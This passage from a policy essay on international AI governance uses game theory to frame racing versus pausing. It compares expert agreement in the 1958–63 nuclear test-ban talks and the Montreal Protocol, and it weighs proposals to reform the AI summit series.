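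In the simpler game, a state should never pause while its rival races, because the damage is the same whether one state races or both do. If the second racer added more than 1 to the damage, a state would do better to pause even if its rival was racing. Governments would then need a shared estimate of how much each extra project adds to the danger, and no survey or scientific report has provided one.

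Both games are also played only once. If states could see each other's choices and respond the following year, racing might not be worthwhile even when *D* was below 1, because a small gain now could lead to years of damaging competition. But this prospect would not deter a state that expected to win a permanent lead in the first year. The games also treat each government as a single decision-maker, although officials disagree and companies make many important choices.

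Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is weak. They list government actions such as the Bletchley Declaration and the network of institutes, but not the Paris and New Delhi texts, which dropped severe risk. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. However, it came out in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the US-China agreement on an incident channel. Both events suggest that concern has grown since Paris, at least about accidents.

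### Nuclear tests: when experts agreed first

Experts from rival powers have agreed on the evidence before. In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to study whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests. They did not discuss whether to ban the tests. They agreed on a design for a network of about 170 land stations and some ships that could detect and identify most underground explosions above 5 kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Under their plan, inspectors would visit some of the places where instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake.

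This was a level 2 agreement (on what the evidence shows), and politicians acted on it quickly. The day after the conference ended, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban. Talks began that October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing for nearly three years.

New data then reopened the scientific dispute. American underground tests that autumn showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American physicists also calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity. The US government wanted the control system to reflect these findings, while Soviet officials suspected they were an excuse for more inspections, which they regarded as spying. When experts from both sides met again in late 1959, they could not agree on how to interpret the data.

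The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 avoided the dispute. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own equipment, but still allowed them underground. Governments had entered the talks because of science, but politics determined when the talks finished and what the treaty left out. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout had given leaders stronger reasons to compromise.

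Joint testing of AI could run into the same problem. An American company might discover that a testing method agreed with China misses a dangerous ability, and Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to trust data they could not check. In 1958 the experts had no agreed way to handle such a discovery. Governments would need one from the start, because new evidence about AI arrives much faster.

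The 1963 treaty also suggests that when experts disagree, governments can begin with a rule they can check. For example, they might agree to report the construction of very large data centres before they agree on how to test a model for deception. Such a rule would leave out some dangers, just as the treaty left out underground tests.

### Ozone: when science and rules developed together

Governments followed a different order when they protected the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

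In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. An expedition under way during the final negotiations provided strong evidence, and a major review confirmed the link in March 1988. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out.

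Scientists therefore warned of the danger first, but governments acted while an important question was still open. They agreed on what to do (level 5) before they had a settled estimate of the damage (level 3). The Montreal Protocol requires governments to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, and it lets them tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty.

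Haas credited a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with helping to bring this about. It also helped that chemical companies could develop substitutes, which DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was well placed to sell. The parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 they paid into a fund to help developing countries comply. In terms of the game, these measures made restraint cheaper and racing less profitable. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the success to a clearly defined subject.

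Frontier AI lacks several of these advantages.

| | Nuclear tests | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments measure | Explosions | Production and trade of chemicals | Abilities that depend partly on how a team runs the test |
| Who can check | Each country, except for small underground tests | Governments, using production and trade figures | Often only the developer |
| Main cost of restraint | Slower weapons development | Replacing the chemicals | Possible loss of an economic and military lead |
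| Pace of new evidence | Years | Years | Months |

The most important difference is how much a country loses by restricting the technology. A country could give up CFCs and keep its refrigerators, but it cannot easily replace the most capable AI with something equally useful and less dangerous. Research on safer designs might eventually produce such a substitute. Until then, scientific agreement about AI will probably affect policy less than agreement about ozone did.

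Still, governments could copy the schedule of reviews. The Seoul ministers planned to work out thresholds before anyone adopted them. Governments could instead adopt a provisional threshold and revise it every year after the new *International AI Safety Report* came out. For example, they might require developers to notify them of any model that can break into a well-defended test network without help, and change the test once it became too easy. This approach would suit harms that build up gradually, but it would be less reassuring if a single mistake could be catastrophic, because governments could not tighten the rule in time.

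### Proposals for reform

In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the summits into two tracks. One would cover the governance and safety of the most advanced AI and bring together the countries leading its development, with the main companies taking part, possibly as observers. The other, on how AI can serve the public interest, would be open to many more countries. A committee of countries from the safety track would set that track's agenda over several years, while the host would choose the topics for the public-interest track.

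They also recommend a small permanent team to work alongside each host's staff. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together. Ministers and technical experts would meet between annual summits to discuss new research and check progress on earlier promises.

These changes would have helped with the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds. A permanent team could have prepared the proposals for Paris, and a safety track would have given ministers a place to discuss them. But Velasco and colleagues would leave each host with final authority over what its summit produces, so the French government could still have refused to publish the proposals. Also requiring every host to report on each unfinished commitment from the previous summit would make it harder to refuse quietly.

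Membership would be difficult to settle. The memo's possible list for the safety track contains 15 countries and the EU, including the United States and China but no country in Africa or Latin America. Only members of that track could host, so Switzerland, which is not on the list, could not have hosted the 2027 summit. A small group may agree on a threshold more quickly, but Kenya or Brazil would have little reason to regard the result as its own. Letting other countries comment on drafts and see the evidence would help, but it would slow the work.

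Governments would also have to choose a host for the permanent team. The OECD has relevant staff, but Velasco and colleagues point out that China is not a member and may not trust it. A UN body would include China but might deter the United States, which reportedly objected even to a mention of the UN in the Paris statement. A team that moved from host to host would avoid this choice but lose some experienced people each time.

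By July 2026, governments had carried out only part of this plan. They had named hosts through 2028, one of the first steps in the 2025 timetable. In their 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. The limited progress over eighteen months suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, which the 2025 memo had called the primary challenge.

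Ó hÉigeartaigh would rather address severe risks outside the summits. Before the New Delhi summit, he argued that trying to steer the series back to the goals of Bletchley Park would be a mistake, because it would mix subjects that people understand better separately and produce weak agreements on all of them. He wanted a dedicated process, built around technical experts, for the security risks of the most advanced models. He thought the United States would accept this more easily than broad regulation, and that countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding.

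Later events partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The United States and China have since agreed to discuss AI directly, while the New Delhi text that both endorsed did not mention risk. He also expected cooperation to start with threats that originate outside governments, and Chinese and Western scientists agreed on that subject in London in 2026. But a separate forum would have the same membership problem as a safety track, and presidents might give it less attention if it were not part of a summit.

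Campos and Touzet would try two tracks first and create a new forum only if that failed. Their model is another Geneva conference, where scientists shared knowledge about peaceful uses of nuclear energy in 1955. They argue that talking about civilian benefits brought technical officials from rival countries together and made it easier to discuss the dangers. This is almost the opposite of Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to keep the subjects apart. Sharing knowledge also carries a risk, since some knowledge about civilian reactors is useful for making weapons, and some knowledge about testing AI is useful for misusing it.

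The Geneva summit could try a safety track without a new treaty. About a dozen governments could use one of the preparatory events that the Swiss Federal Office of Communications has announced to compare their estimates for a single risk, such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, and publish the reasons for any differences. Someone would then need to pass the unfinished work on to the United Arab Emirates for the 2028 summit.
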